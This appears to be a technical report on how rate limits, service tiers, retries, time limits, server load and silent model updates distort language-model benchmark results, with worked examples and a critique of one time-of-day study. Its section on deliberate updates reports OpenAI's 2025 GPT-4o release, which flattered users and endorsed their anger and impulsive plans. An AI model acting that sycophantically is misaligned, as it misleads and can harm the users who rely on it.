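Batch service suits benchmarks in which each question needs one answer. It does not suit agents, because each call depends on the result of the previous one, and 100 calls could take 100 days in the worst case. Batch service has its own limits, and Anthropic exempts it from ramp limits. Google's *Flex inference* recommends the flex tier for offline evaluations and leaderboards, but the harness must then handle evictions, and Google advises a timeout of at least ten minutes per request.

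An evaluator who pays for priority service to get steady response times may still have some requests handled by standard service. Google moves excess requests to standard service without returning an error. Microsoft may do the same on Azure when a customer's priority traffic grows by more than half in under 15 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, OpenAI downgrades requests to its priority service, now called Fast mode, only in rare cases, when the service is already slow and the customer's traffic is growing too fast. Anthropic's default setting, `auto`, uses priority capacity if the customer has any available and standard capacity otherwise.

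A colleague can also change the service tier without editing the harness. If someone switches an OpenAI project to Fast mode, requests that name no tier gradually switch to it. The evaluator should therefore name the tier in every request and save the tier listed in the response. Providers say the tiers differ in speed, price and reliability, not in the model, but they may use different machines or batch sizes, so it is best not to mix tiers within a comparison.

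### How a refusal becomes a wrong score

A harness that runs out of retries may save an empty answer, which the scorer marks as wrong. Promptfoo's *Rate Limits* gives a default of three retries. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* explains that Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), retries indefinitely by default. An hour of overload could therefore leave gaps in one evaluator's results and only delay another's. If a question still ends in an error, Inspect normally stops the run. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, the evaluator can instead let the run continue and either leave failed questions unscored or score whatever the model had produced.

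Small runs can also lose requests to rate-limit errors. In a post on Google's developer forum, *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*, one user reported that about 4.6% of 1,987 requests still failed after five retries, with usage well below the quota. This is a single anecdote, but it fits Google Cloud's explanation that other customers' demand can cause such errors.

A truncated answer is harder to notice than an empty one because the scorer still has text to score. If a connection fails after the answer has begun to arrive, OpenAI may report the error inside the stream of text instead of with an error code. A harness that checks only the code could save the fragment as a complete answer. A time limit on each request can also leave a fragment that the harness saves as complete. With a one-minute limit, a model can produce 6,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second, but only 3,000 at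 50 tokens a second. The developer blog tianpan.co (2026) describes reasoning being cut off this way at busy times, but this is a practitioner's account, not a measurement.

A gateway can hide the refusal by sending the question to another provider, or even to a cheaper model. If 20% of questions go to a fallback that scores 10 points lower, the overall score falls by 2 points, and this may happen only on busy days. When the service reports that a different model answered, Inspect calculates the cost using that model's price. The harness should save the reported model name with every answer, and the evaluator should compare it with the model requested.

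### When hard questions fail more often

If failures struck at random, an evaluator could drop the unanswered questions and lose only some precision. But hard questions usually take longer to answer and use more tokens, which makes them more likely to hit a time or token limit. The problem is worse for agents. Suppose each model call has a 0.5% chance of failing for good, and one failed call ends the task. The chance of losing a task with *n* calls is

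$$1-(1-0.005)^n$$

This is 5% for a task with 10 calls and 39% for a task with 100.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 easy questions, of which the model can answer 80%, and 100 hard ones, of which it can answer 30%. The model's true accuracy is (320 + 30) / 500 = 70%. Suppose also that 5% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones fail, and that within each group the failures are unrelated to whether the model would have answered correctly.

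| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Failed requests | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Answers received | 380 | 70 | 450 |
| Correct answers | 304 | 21 | 325 |

The score is inaccurate whether the evaluator counts failed requests as wrong answers or drops them. Counting them gives 325 / 500 = 65.0%, while dropping them gives 325 / 450 = 72.2%, which is too high because the remaining questions are easier than the full set.

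The evaluator can still calculate bounds. With *N* questions, *C* correct answers and *F* failures, the score from a complete run would have been between

$$\frac{C}{N}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{C+F}{N}$$

The range here is 65% to 75%. Asking more questions does not narrow it if the same share of requests keeps failing, and sampling noise adds further uncertainty.

If the evaluator knows which questions are hard, weighting the easy and hard groups by their original sizes can give a better estimate. The model got 80% of the answered easy questions right and 30% of the answered hard ones. Applying those rates to the original 400 easy and 100 hard questions gives 70% again. This method works only if, within each group, whether a request failed is unrelated to whether the model would have answered correctly. The evaluator cannot check this from the answers that arrived.

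Missing answers can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model answers all 500 questions and scores 68%. It leads the first model by 3 points if the evaluator counts failed requests as wrong, but trails by 4.2 points if the evaluator drops them. Comparing the models only on the 450 questions that both answered would be fairer, but it would give less information about hard questions.

Some published results have gaps of this size. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, when it evaluated its models o3 and o4-mini. The missing 23 tasks are 4.6% of the test. A model that scored 70% on the other 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

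### Time limits for agents

Slow responses can make an agent fail a task even when every request succeeds. Suppose a task needs 100 model calls, one after another, and the harness allows 30 minutes. At 8 seconds per call, they take about 13 minutes. At 20 seconds per call, they would take about 33 minutes, so the harness stops the agent after 90 calls. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, Inspect still scores such attempts, nearly always as incorrect. The log will show a failed task even though the model might have solved it at the faster speed.

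Inspect's `time_limit` measures clock time, while its `working_limit` excludes time spent waiting, including refused requests, pauses before retries, and waits for a free connection. A slow request that succeeds still counts as working time. If the 12 extra seconds per call come from refusals and pauses, the agent above uses only 13 minutes of working time and can finish. If they come from the server generating text more slowly, the agent uses 33 minutes of working time, and a 30-minute working limit still stops it.

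Inspect's separation of working time from waiting time is also imperfect. With some services, including Azure AI and SageMaker, Inspect cannot distinguish a successful request from retries made inside the provider's software package, so it counts those retries as working time. It also leaves out work that an agent's background processes do during a wait. UK AISI therefore advises evaluators to set a clock-time limit as well as a working-time limit, and gives an example with 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes of clock time.

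When an evaluation isn't measuring speed, a limit on tokens or model calls is better than a time limit, because those counts don't depend on how busy the server is. The evaluator can keep a time limit to stop agents that hang, but it should be long enough that working agents almost never reach it.

### Anthropic's study of infrastructure noise

Failures on the evaluator's own machines look much the same in the results. In 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported a test of how much such failures matter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Each agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource configurations. The strictest stopped any container that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources,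 even briefly, and the most generous had no cap.

The share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% in the strictest resource configuration to 0.5% in the most generous, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points (*p* < 0.01). When Anthropic allowed three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the score did not change significantly (*p* = 0.40), because most of the agents that had crashed were heading for a wrong solution anyway. In this range, counting crashes as wrong was nearly correct. Dropping the 5.8% of crashed tasks instead would have raised a score of 50% to 53.1%.

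Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. The agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, some models first install many standard data-science packages, which exhausts a small container's memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed with or without the extra memory. Extra memory changed what the benchmark measured as well as how reliably it ran. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 problems with 10 attempts each.

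This experiment varied the evaluator's containers, not the API, so its 6-point difference is not an estimate of the effect of rate limits or server load. Anthropic also mentions that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because API latency varies, but it calls this anecdotal and did not measure it. Its advice to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points, unless the configurations are known and matched, is also based on the container results. Ordinary variation between runs can be as large as the 6-point difference. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

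The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A model that writes three times as much will lose more time when the API slows down, so even a uniform limit can affect models unequally.

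### Running an evaluation with few failures

The first step is to cap the number of requests in progress at once. The number needed is the sending rate multiplied by the time each request takes. At 40 requests a minute, with each taking 30 seconds, 20 connections are enough, and more would only lead to rejected requests. Inspect can adjust the cap automatically. It starts at 20 connections, increases them quickly until it meets a 429 error, then cuts the number by a fifth and raises it slowly again. Server errors and timeouts pause the increase but don't trigger a cut, since they usually aren't caused by the evaluator's traffic. UK AISI warns against setting the cap too low with agents, because long gaps between an agent's calls can let its prefix cache expire, which raises the cost and uses up more of the input limit. A fixed number of connections is better for latency tests, because an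 adaptive one could load each model differently.

After a temporary refusal, the harness should wait at least as long as the `Retry-After` header asks. If there is no such header, it should wait longer after each failure and add a random amount. If the first wait is *w* seconds and the longest allowed is *M*, the wait after the *k*th failure is

$$\min(M,\; w\cdot 2^{k-1})+\text{a random delay}$$

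Inspect waits 3 seconds before the first retry, about 25 minutes before the tenth, and 30 minutes before each one after that. The random delay prevents 50 requests refused at the same moment from all being retried at the same moment.

Retries can multiply without the evaluator noticing. The OpenAI and Anthropic software packages each retry twice by default, so one call can send three requests. If the harness retries the call three times, one question can produce 12 requests. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the limit, which makes the overload last longer. The evaluator should switch off retries in either the package or the harness. The harness should also stop immediately on billing errors. If it treats Anthropic's spending-cap error like any other 429, it could keep retrying until the next month.

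For every attempt, including failed ones, the harness should log:

- the start and end times, and the time spent waiting
- the status code, the detailed error code and the provider's request identifier
- the model, provider and service tier that the response reports
- the token counts and the reason the answer ended

Inspect records its connection changes in the evaluation log, and the evaluator can turn on logging of every HTTP request. Some tools make failures easy to lose. LangChain explains that one LangSmith setting leaves errored runs out of the experiment and lets the evaluator fill the gaps later. An evaluator who uses this setting should keep a separate record of the original failures.

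The evaluator should then rerun the failed requests with exactly the same settings. This is safe when the provider rejected a request before the model began to write, because the rejection cannot depend on the answer. In an agent task, the harness should retry only the failed call and keep the work done so far.

Rerunning timeouts and crashes can inflate the score. Suppose an agent solves a task in half of its attempts, fails in a quarter, and gets stuck and times out in the rest. Its success rate is 50%. If the evaluator reruns every timeout until the agent finishes, the success rate becomes 0.50 / 0.75 = 66.7%, because each rerun replaces an unsuccessful attempt. UK AISI warns of this effect and recommends checking whether retried questions have noticeably different results from the others. The evaluator should decide before the run which errors qualify for a rerun, and keep the first complete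 answer whether it is right or wrong.

If some questions still have no answer, the evaluator should report how many and give the bounds.

### When service failures should count

Failed requests get in the way of measuring what a model can do, but they count as results when measuring how well a product works. A company choosing a model for live customer support needs to know how often customers will get a correct answer in time. For that purpose, a request that fails because the server is overloaded is as bad as a wrong answer.

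The evaluator can report the two parts separately. In the example above, the service answered 90% of the questions and the model got 72.2% of those right. Multiplying the two rates gives the 65.0% that a customer would experience. The separate figures show whether a better model or a more reliable provider would help more, although the 72.2% still reflects an easier set of questions.

A product test also has to copy the product's account tier, service level, number of retries, fallback model and longest acceptable wait, because these are all part of what the customer gets. Using more retries than the product allows would hide failures that users face, while a new account with low limits would produce failures that an established company would not see. Evaluators also need to decide whether refusals by a safety filter count as part of the result. By default, Inspect scores whatever the agent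 produced, which suits a product test but not a test of the underlying model.

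## Testing whether results depend on the time of day

A product test that copies the customer's account, retries and deadlines can still mislead if it runs when few customers are using the service. Hosted services slow down when demand is high, as several research teams have measured. Some users believe the answers also get worse at busy times, but the main evidence is one study of one physics question, and its headline figure is not well supported.

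### How much speed varies

In *SoccerRAG*, Strand, Gautam and colleagues (2024) timed ten questions to a football database during and outside US working hours. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo took 22.56% longer during working hours, and GPT-4 Turbo took 46.5% longer. Both models are now old, so these percentages are not a guide to current services. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-4.1 agent over five days in 2025 and found that OpenAI's service responded faster at the weekend.

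Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, found much wider swings. From 23 to 27 July 2025, they sent the same request every hour to models from five providers, asking for a story of up to 512 tokens. Together AI's fastest response from Llama 3.1 405B took 6.50 seconds and its slowest took 449.89 seconds, a 69-fold difference. This ratio compares the two most extreme of about 120 calls, so it shows how much individual calls can differ. The ratio between busy and quiet hours would be far smaller.

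The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across all calls was 3.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36.8% for GPT-4o and 135.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. It also varied by location. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 42.6% from South Carolina and 106.4% from Utah, compared with 135.2% from Wisconsin. On 24 July, the 405-billion-parameter Llama was faster than the 70-billion one, although it needs far more computation per token. Anyone who compared the two only on that day would have been wrong about which is normally faster.

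Over three days in September 2025, GPT-4o responded faster and more consistently on OpenAI's priority tier than on its default tier. The average response time was 5.08 seconds instead of 9.39, and the coefficient of variation was 15.9% instead of 26.1%. Together AI's dedicated endpoints, which customers do not share, also had more consistent response times than its shared ones, but they cost more.

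In a latency comparison, the evaluator should call all the models within the same hour, in random order, and repeat this at busy and quiet times. The report should give the dates, time zone, location and service tier. An average hides rare long delays, so *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing the 50th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of total time, time to first token and generation speed.

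### How load turns slow answers into failed ones

*Late but Valuable* (2026) measured how often load makes answers miss a deadline, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one GPU. With a single request in progress, the server generated 39 tokens a second. With 49 to 56 in progress, it generated 938 tokens a second in total, but only about 17 to 19 for each request.

If the first token arrives after *t*<sub>0</sub> seconds and the rest follow at *r* tokens a second, an answer of *n* tokens meets a deadline of *s* seconds only if roughly

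$$n \le r(s-t_0)$$

With a 45-second deadline, the longest answer that could arrive in time fell from about 1,500 tokens at low load to 600 at high load. At high load, the median reasoning answer was about 1,260 tokens long, and only 1.4% of reasoning answers were valid and on time. A test of whether load affects answer quality therefore needs a generous deadline and must count late, refused and cut-off answers separately from wrong ones.

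### Three months of one physics question

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, tried to isolate quality by holding everything else fixed. They chose a multiple-choice question from the German Physics Olympiad about how long two batteries can power two bulbs in different circuits. Only one of its four options is correct. The model earned 0.25 points for each option it correctly selected or left out.

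They sent the question to the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` at temperature 1, ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They lost nine time points to technical problems and filled them in with the overall average. The other 693 time points produced 6,930 answers, with an average score of 0.632. Scores showed no significant upward or downward trend (*p* = 0.30). They were lowest on Sundays and Mondays, and lower from 21:00 to 03:00 German time than from 06:00 to 18:00.

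To test for rhythms, Tschisgale and Wulff used Fourier analysis, which describes a series of measurements as a sum of waves. Each wave has a period, such as 24 hours or seven days, and a power, which measures how much the wave contributes to the rises and falls. If scores rose every morning and fell every night, the 24-hour wave would have high power. The researchers computed the spectrum, meaning the power at each frequency, for overlapping stretches of about 22 days and averaged the results, which gives a steadier but less detailed spectrum.

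Random scores also contain a little of every wave, so the analysis needs a threshold. Tschisgale and Wulff shuffled the order of the time points 1,000 times, which keeps the same scores but removes any link between score and time. They called a wave significant if its power in the real series was higher than in 95% of the shuffled ones, and six waves met this threshold.

| Period | Power | Tschisgale and Wulff's interpretation |
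|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.000251 | Weekly rhythm |
| 5.5 days | 0.000210 | The same weekly rhythm, blurred by the method |
| 30.9 hours | 0.000224 | Daily rhythm that changes over the week |
| 21.0 hours | 0.000271 | Daily rhythm that changes over the week |
| 9.6 hours | 0.000229 | Finer detail of the daily rhythm |
| 8.6 hours | 0.000207 | Finer detail of the daily rhythm |

None of the peaks is at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain that if the daily rhythm is stronger on some days than on others, its power moves to frequencies on either side of one cycle per day. A weekly change would put these "sidebands" at

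$$\frac{24}{1+1/7}=21.0\text{ hours}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{24}{1-1/7}=28.0\text{ hours}$$

The first matches a peak exactly, and they attribute the gap between 28.0 and 30.9 hours to the limited resolution of the spectrum.

Tschisgale and Wulff then added up the six powers and divided the total by the variance of the ten-answer averages, which gave 20.3%. Together, the six waves could move the score by up to 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that a study confined to a few hours or days could overstate or understate a model's performance, and they recommend hourly measurements over at least a full week.

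### Checking the 20% figure

The following check is this report's own calculation, based on the summary figures in the paper and not on the raw answers.

Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so sampling noise alone gives averages of ten answers a variance of

$$\frac{0.260^2}{10}=0.00676$$

The total variance implied by the published result is

$$\frac{0.001392}{0.203}\approx 0.00686$$

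The two are almost equal. Real differences between time points account for about 1 to 2% of the variance, although rounding and the nine filled-in points could move this estimate by one or two percentage points. The estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, because a variance calculated from 693 averages is accurate only to within about √(2/692) = 5.4%. If real variation had made up 20% of the total, the averages should have had a standard deviation of about 0.091, but it was 0.083.

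Six waves could have passed the test by chance. The spectrum has about 88 frequencies, and each would have a 5% chance of passing in pure noise, so about four should pass. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass in slightly over a quarter of pure-noise series.

Once those six waves pass the threshold, a total near 20% is almost automatic. For noise of this size, the threshold at each frequency is about 0.00021, or 3% of the total variance, so any six waves that pass will together seem to explain at least 18%. The calculation selects the largest waves and counts all their variance as rhythm, including the part that noise contributed.

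A stricter test would compare the real peaks with the tallest peak anywhere in each shuffled spectrum. To pass, a real peak would have to be higher than 95% of those, or above roughly 0.00034. The tallest of the six reached only 0.000271.

The peaks also match the predicted rhythm only loosely. Tschisgale and Wulff link the 9.6-hour peak to a 12-hour wave that changes over the week, with sidebands at 10.6 and 9.2 hours, but a weekly change would put the sidebands at 11.2 and 12.9 hours (two cycles a day plus or minus one-seventh). Their general formula also allows changes at multiples of the weekly frequency, so sidebands could appear at every seventh of a cycle per day. These are about three frequency steps apart in this spectrum, so nearly any peak would be close to one.

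The data do not establish that periodic variation explains 20% of the variance, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. The upper end of the 95% range is about 12% of the variance, which corresponds to real differences between time points with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Differences of that size could matter when two models have similar scores.

Tschisgale and Wulff have put their data and code in a public repository, so anyone can apply the stricter threshold to the full series. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication or critique, and Tschisgale and Wulff do not appear to have replied further.

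### Other evidence, and why load might matter

The latency studies that also looked at answers found no clear loss of quality. Strand and colleagues found no significant drop at peak hours in how consistently the models answered correctly, but they used only ten questions. Diefenbacher and colleagues found that their agent's average performance was fairly stable over the five days, but they excluded failed runs from the comparison, five on the Monday and four on the Wednesday. They considered this failure rate normal because other tests with 16 runs had similar rates. Neither study could have detected a difference of a few points.

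A provider could save computation at busy times by shortening prompts, sending requests to a quantised copy of the model, or choosing tokens from a smaller vocabulary. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest all three, but they have no evidence that OpenAI did any of them and call the link to load speculative. Scores were highest at 09:00 in Germany, which is night in North America, and this is consistent with an effect of load. The low Sunday scores are harder to explain this way, because Tschisgale and Wulff also cite evidence that usage falls at weekends.

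A provider could also save computation by making a model reason less. According to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic changed its default reasoning effort in 2026 and reversed the change on 7 April. The blogger treats this as an example of how a new default can silently lower quality. A changed default would shift scores from the day it took effect, whereas a reduction made in response to load would come and go with demand.

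In a September 2025 account of several faults, Anthropic said that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice, says that it never does so intentionally and attributes the poor answers to unrelated bugs. In an April 2024 comment, Anthropic employee Jason Clinton said that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file (reproduced in Willison, 2024). By the time of the 2025 faults, Anthropic was running Claude on three hardware platforms (InfoQ, 2025), so Clinton's description of identical servers no longer fits the whole service.

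These statements are evidence against a deliberate policy at Anthropic. They don't show what OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, and because they deny only intent, they don't rule out accidents. Larger batches can change individual answers through rounding, but there is no obvious reason they would make answers worse on average. A gateway is a more likely source of a real daily pattern, because it may send more requests to a lower-precision provider whenever another provider slows down.

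### An experiment that would settle the question

A convincing test would use several tasks, several providers and a control that other users' traffic can't affect. Tschisgale and Wulff call for more tasks, more frequent sampling and a comparison with locally run models. The best control is an open model run on the evaluator's own machine with a fixed batch size, alongside hosted copies of the same model. Evaluators can test closed models such as OpenAI's on the same schedule, but can't run them locally as a control.

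Every hour, the harness would send the same questions to every endpoint in random order, with response caches off and timeouts long enough for slow answers to finish. The questions should be ones that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, because a small decline may not show up on questions it always answers correctly. The harness would also record the time to first token and generation speed, which roughly indicate load.

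If load lowers quality, scores on the hosted copies should fall in busy hours while scores on the local copy stay level. Within each endpoint, the hours with the slowest responses should also tend to have the lowest scores. This second comparison helps because time of day is only a proxy for load, and a provider with customers around the world may be busiest at an unexpected hour. If the local copy shows the same daily pattern, the cause is probably the analysis or chance.

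The evaluator should choose the busy hours before seeing any scores, which replaces 88 tests with one. For a right-or-wrong benchmark, the required number of answers in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single answer and *d* is the difference to detect. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With *σ* = 0.5, the largest possible value, and *d* = 0.02, each group needs about 9,800 answers. Sixty questions an hour for two weeks would produce 20,160 per endpoint, or 10,080 in each group if half the hours count as busy.

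Tschisgale and Wulff recommend measuring hourly for a week, which would produce 1,680 answers at ten an hour. On their own question, that is enough to detect a difference of about 3.6 points between two equal groups of hours. Most evaluators will not run either experiment for one benchmark score, but spreading the run over several days reduces the risk that an unusual hour determines the result.

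## What can change behind a fixed model name

When a run is spread over several days, the provider has more time to change the service. Unlike a slowdown, an update or a fault usually lasts until someone reverses or fixes it, and the model name in the evaluator's code can stay the same throughout.

### The layers of a served model

The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are only one of the layers that determine its answers. As of November 2026, Anthropic promises to keep some of these layers fixed for each Claude model ID.

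| Layer | How a change can alter results | Does a Claude model ID fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model has different habits or abilities | Yes |
| Numerical precision | Different rounding changes some answers | Not mentioned |
| Inference software and hardware | A fault can select the wrong tokens | No |
| Routing | A machine with a different setup answers | No |
| Safety filters | More or fewer questions go unanswered | No |
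| System prompt | Answers become shorter or more cautious | Anthropic's changes to its apps' prompt don't apply to the API |
| Default reasoning effort | The model reasons for more or less time | Only if it is part of the "configuration", which Anthropic doesn't define |
| Surrounding product | The model gets different tools, or less of its earlier work | No |

The same model name can also refer to differently configured models at different companies. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently on each. The hosting company Together AI discloses that it serves gpt-oss-120B in a four-bit format, but Groq, another host, doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

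A provider's chatbot can differ from its API too. Anthropic periodically rewrites the system prompt in its apps, and its *System prompts* explains that these updates don't reach API customers. If an evaluator typed questions into the app in March and sent them through the API in June, the two tests would differ in system prompt as well as date.

### What a snapshot identifier promises

In September 2025, Anthropic told developers that models with the same snapshot date were "identical across all platforms and do not change". Faults in its serving system that month affected its own API far more than Amazon's or Google's. Anthropic's promise now covers only the weights and configuration.

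Each provider sets its own rules for when an alias switches to a new model. Google's auto-updated alias for a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version, and Groq automatically redirects requests for some older Llama names to newer models, according to Abraham and Bucknall. As of October 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. An evaluator who knows only the release date therefore doesn't know exactly when the new model began answering.

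An alias can even refer to different models for different customers on the same day. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that the model behind an alias for its cybersecurity models can change and depends on the access it has approved for the account. Two evaluators could therefore publish different scores under the same model name without either making a mistake.

Snapshots also expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. During those 143 days, anyone repeating a test first run on Anthropic's API had to switch hosts, which risked adding a platform effect to the comparison.

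Replicate, a hosting company, offers the strongest guarantee that Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a string calculated from the deployment's contents, so any change produces a different hash. An evaluator who records the hash can return to the same version later, although rounding may still vary with the batch. Abraham and Bucknall found no way for outsiders to confirm that the model developers they studied were serving the same system as the one in the published evaluation.

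### How far two versions can differ

The best-known measurement of such differences is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the study did not catch a silent update. It measured what would happen to someone whose alias moved from one snapshot to the other. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

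| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Counting "happy numbers", a puzzle about squaring digits | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct |
| Writing code that runs without editing | 52% | 10% |
| Answering opinion-survey questions | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| Answering sensitive questions | 21% answered | 5% answered |
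| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.1% correct |
| Questions that combine several facts | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers, by contrast, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Where the researchers checked background variation, the changes between versions were much larger. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion on 27% of survey questions in June than in March, whereas repeating the survey on a single version changed 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

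Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of capability, because it may still be able to do a task but no longer do it in response to a particular prompt. They pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so when the model went from nearly always answering "prime" in March to nearly always answering "composite" in June, its capability seemed to collapse.

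Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on the primes but rose from 70.4% to 99.8% on the composites. The same update could therefore look like a large decline or a large improvement, depending on the choice of questions.

It is less clear how well the March model could do the task. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its step-by-step answers, judged the logic mostly sound, and found the correct conclusion in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model often listed the possible factors and then gave a conclusion without dividing by any of them. They tested it on 500 composites with no factors below 30, and it usually called these prime. The composites Chen and colleagues added included easy ones, such as the even number 16450, which probably explains why the model was more accurate on their set.

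The drop in code that ran without editing came mostly from formatting. The June model put Markdown quotation marks around its code, and the automatic judge rejected them. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the share of correct solutions rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

Despite these criticisms, the changes can still distort an evaluation. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy on the prime-number test by 24.4 percentage points in March but by only 0.1 points in June, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4 between the two versions. An evaluator who kept using the March prompt would have measured how well an old prompt suited a new model. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall.

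### Deliberate updates

DeepSeek has offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the name so that customers' existing software would continue to work, and it listed the upgrades in its public release notes, where anyone could look up the version and date. But if a paper names only `deepseek-chat`, readers have to work out which model it tested from the dates of the run, if the paper gives them.

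OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how quickly a chatbot can change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout to ChatGPT began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

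Someone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT that week could have tested the old model, the new model, the new model with an altered prompt, and then the old model again. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later said its release notes had contained too little detail.

Providers change live systems partly to improve them. OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The rollback was a safety fix, and if OpenAI had kept the model unchanged for reproducibility, users would have continued to receive the harmful answers.

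Other changes aim to save time or computation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three in its coding agent in 2026:

| Change | Dates | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits, which had made the program look frozen |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster and cheaper restarts |
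| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter answers, mainly from the wordy Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic says that none of these changes affected the API, so a benchmark that called Opus 4.6 directly would have been unaffected. A benchmark run through Claude Code could have been affected by all three, two of which were in effect at once from 26 March to 7 April. An evaluator who set the reasoning effort explicitly would have avoided the first change, which Anthropic did explain to users in a dialog in Claude Code.

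The new default had scored only slightly lower in Anthropic's internal tests and was much faster on most tasks. Users disagreed with the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change. The word limits in the prompt were 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Anthropic did not publish that evaluation's size or error bar, so the 3% is at best a rough guide.

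Without a provider's account, outsiders can rarely tell why behaviour changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI could point that name to an updated version, so an update is a plausible cause. But the study did not state how small a change its test could reliably detect.

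### Faults in the serving system

In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of answers from several Claude models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how they arose.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could accept longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.

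The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. In an agent evaluation, the fault could therefore have affected every step of some tasks and no step of others.

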